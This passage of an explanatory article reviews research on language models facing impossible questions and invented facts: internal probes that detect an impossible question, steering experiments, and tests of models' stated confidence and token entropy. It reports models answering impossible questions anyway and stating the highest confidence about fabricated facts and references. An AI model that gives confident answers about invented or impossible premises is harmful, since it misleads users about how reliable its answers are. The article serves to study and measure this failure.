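Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for the same pattern inside models. They wrote mathematics and programming questions in matched pairs, one answerable and one impossible. Models sometimes answer 0 when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and "True" when asked for the result of a Python command that produces an error because it treats a number as text.

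Before a model writes anything, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Du and Hu calculated the average difference between these lists for impossible and answerable questions, after removing the variation that answerable questions share. The result is a single direction, and they scored each new question by how closely the model's internal state pointed along it. The average AUC was 0.939 across 11 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

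The models therefore carried a usable signal that something was wrong. This signal was almost unrelated to the direction that governs refusals of harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones). That is not very surprising, since harmful requests have little in common with impossible questions, such as one about an undefined cotangent. A more informative comparison is with a third direction, which separates impossible questions that a model flagged from those it answered anyway. Its cosine with the recognition signal was about 0.40, so the two overlapped only partly.

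To test whether the readable signal affects the answer or is only a by-product, Du and Hu added the direction to the model's internal state while it was writing. In the clearest cases, this switched the model between treating a question as valid and treating it as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. When they pushed Mistral-7B towards "impossible" on answerable programming questions, the share of changed responses rose from 2% at the weakest setting to 35% at the strongest. Language models labelled most of these responses and one of the researchers checked uncertain cases, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

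The finding covers questions that break a formal rule. Whether models have a similar signal for BullshitBench's invented frameworks is an open question, though GPT-5.4 shows similar outward behavior there, where it tends to question a premise and then solve the problem.

### Stated confidence about invented facts

Chatbot users rarely see probabilities, but they can ask the chatbot how sure it is. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families how sure they were. Their queries covered well-known facts, true but implausible facts (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), unknowable things, such as whether it will rain next Thursday, and plausible-sounding inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

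Stated confidence was moderate for facts the models knew, lower for the unknowable questions and highest for the plausible inventions. It predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance: a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in only about a third of comparisons.

Reversing the signal would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, but it would be unreliable because the pattern depends on the mix of questions. A set with many unknowable questions and few invented syndromes could easily produce the opposite result.

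The models' token probabilities did better. The entropy of the distribution from which a model picks each token had an AUC of 0.757 across the models combined. This entropy is much closer to confidence as Gupta and colleagues measured it, since it comes from the model's output distribution rather than from what the model writes about its confidence. Entropy failed on citations, where the models were more certain of fabricated references than of real ones.

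Mason and Anand also offer a proof that a model can't be honest if it works from the question alone. Imagine a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. If the study exists, the model should report it, and if it doesn't, the model should abstain. The question is the same in both cases, so one fixed model can't do both reliably. The proof is valid but shows less than it seems to, because a model only has to be right about the actual world, and if the study existed, the model could have learned about it in training.

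### Adapting the two measures

The agreement test works the same way when a model chooses from fixed options. The formula for chance agreement is the same, with the shares of A, B, C and D replacing the label shares. The confidence test also works if the developer reveals the probabilities of the letters. But adding an "I don't know" option lowers the target for agreement from 25% to about 0%, as an "invalid" label does for a classifier.

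Free answers need new definitions.

| Test | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed, options kept | Same definition | Same definition, using the letters' probabilities |
| Image removed, free answer | Needs a rule for when two answers count as the same | Replaced by the share of inputs the model declines |
| Nonsense question | Undefined without a valid original | Replaced by the share of inputs the model rejects |

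For missing images, *Mirage Probes* requires similar wording as well as the same answer, so the agreement score depends on the similarity threshold. BullshitBench has no valid originals, so researchers would have to write a sensible version of each question, as Du and Hu did for their impossible questions. Researchers could also use these versions to measure how often a model rejects valid questions.
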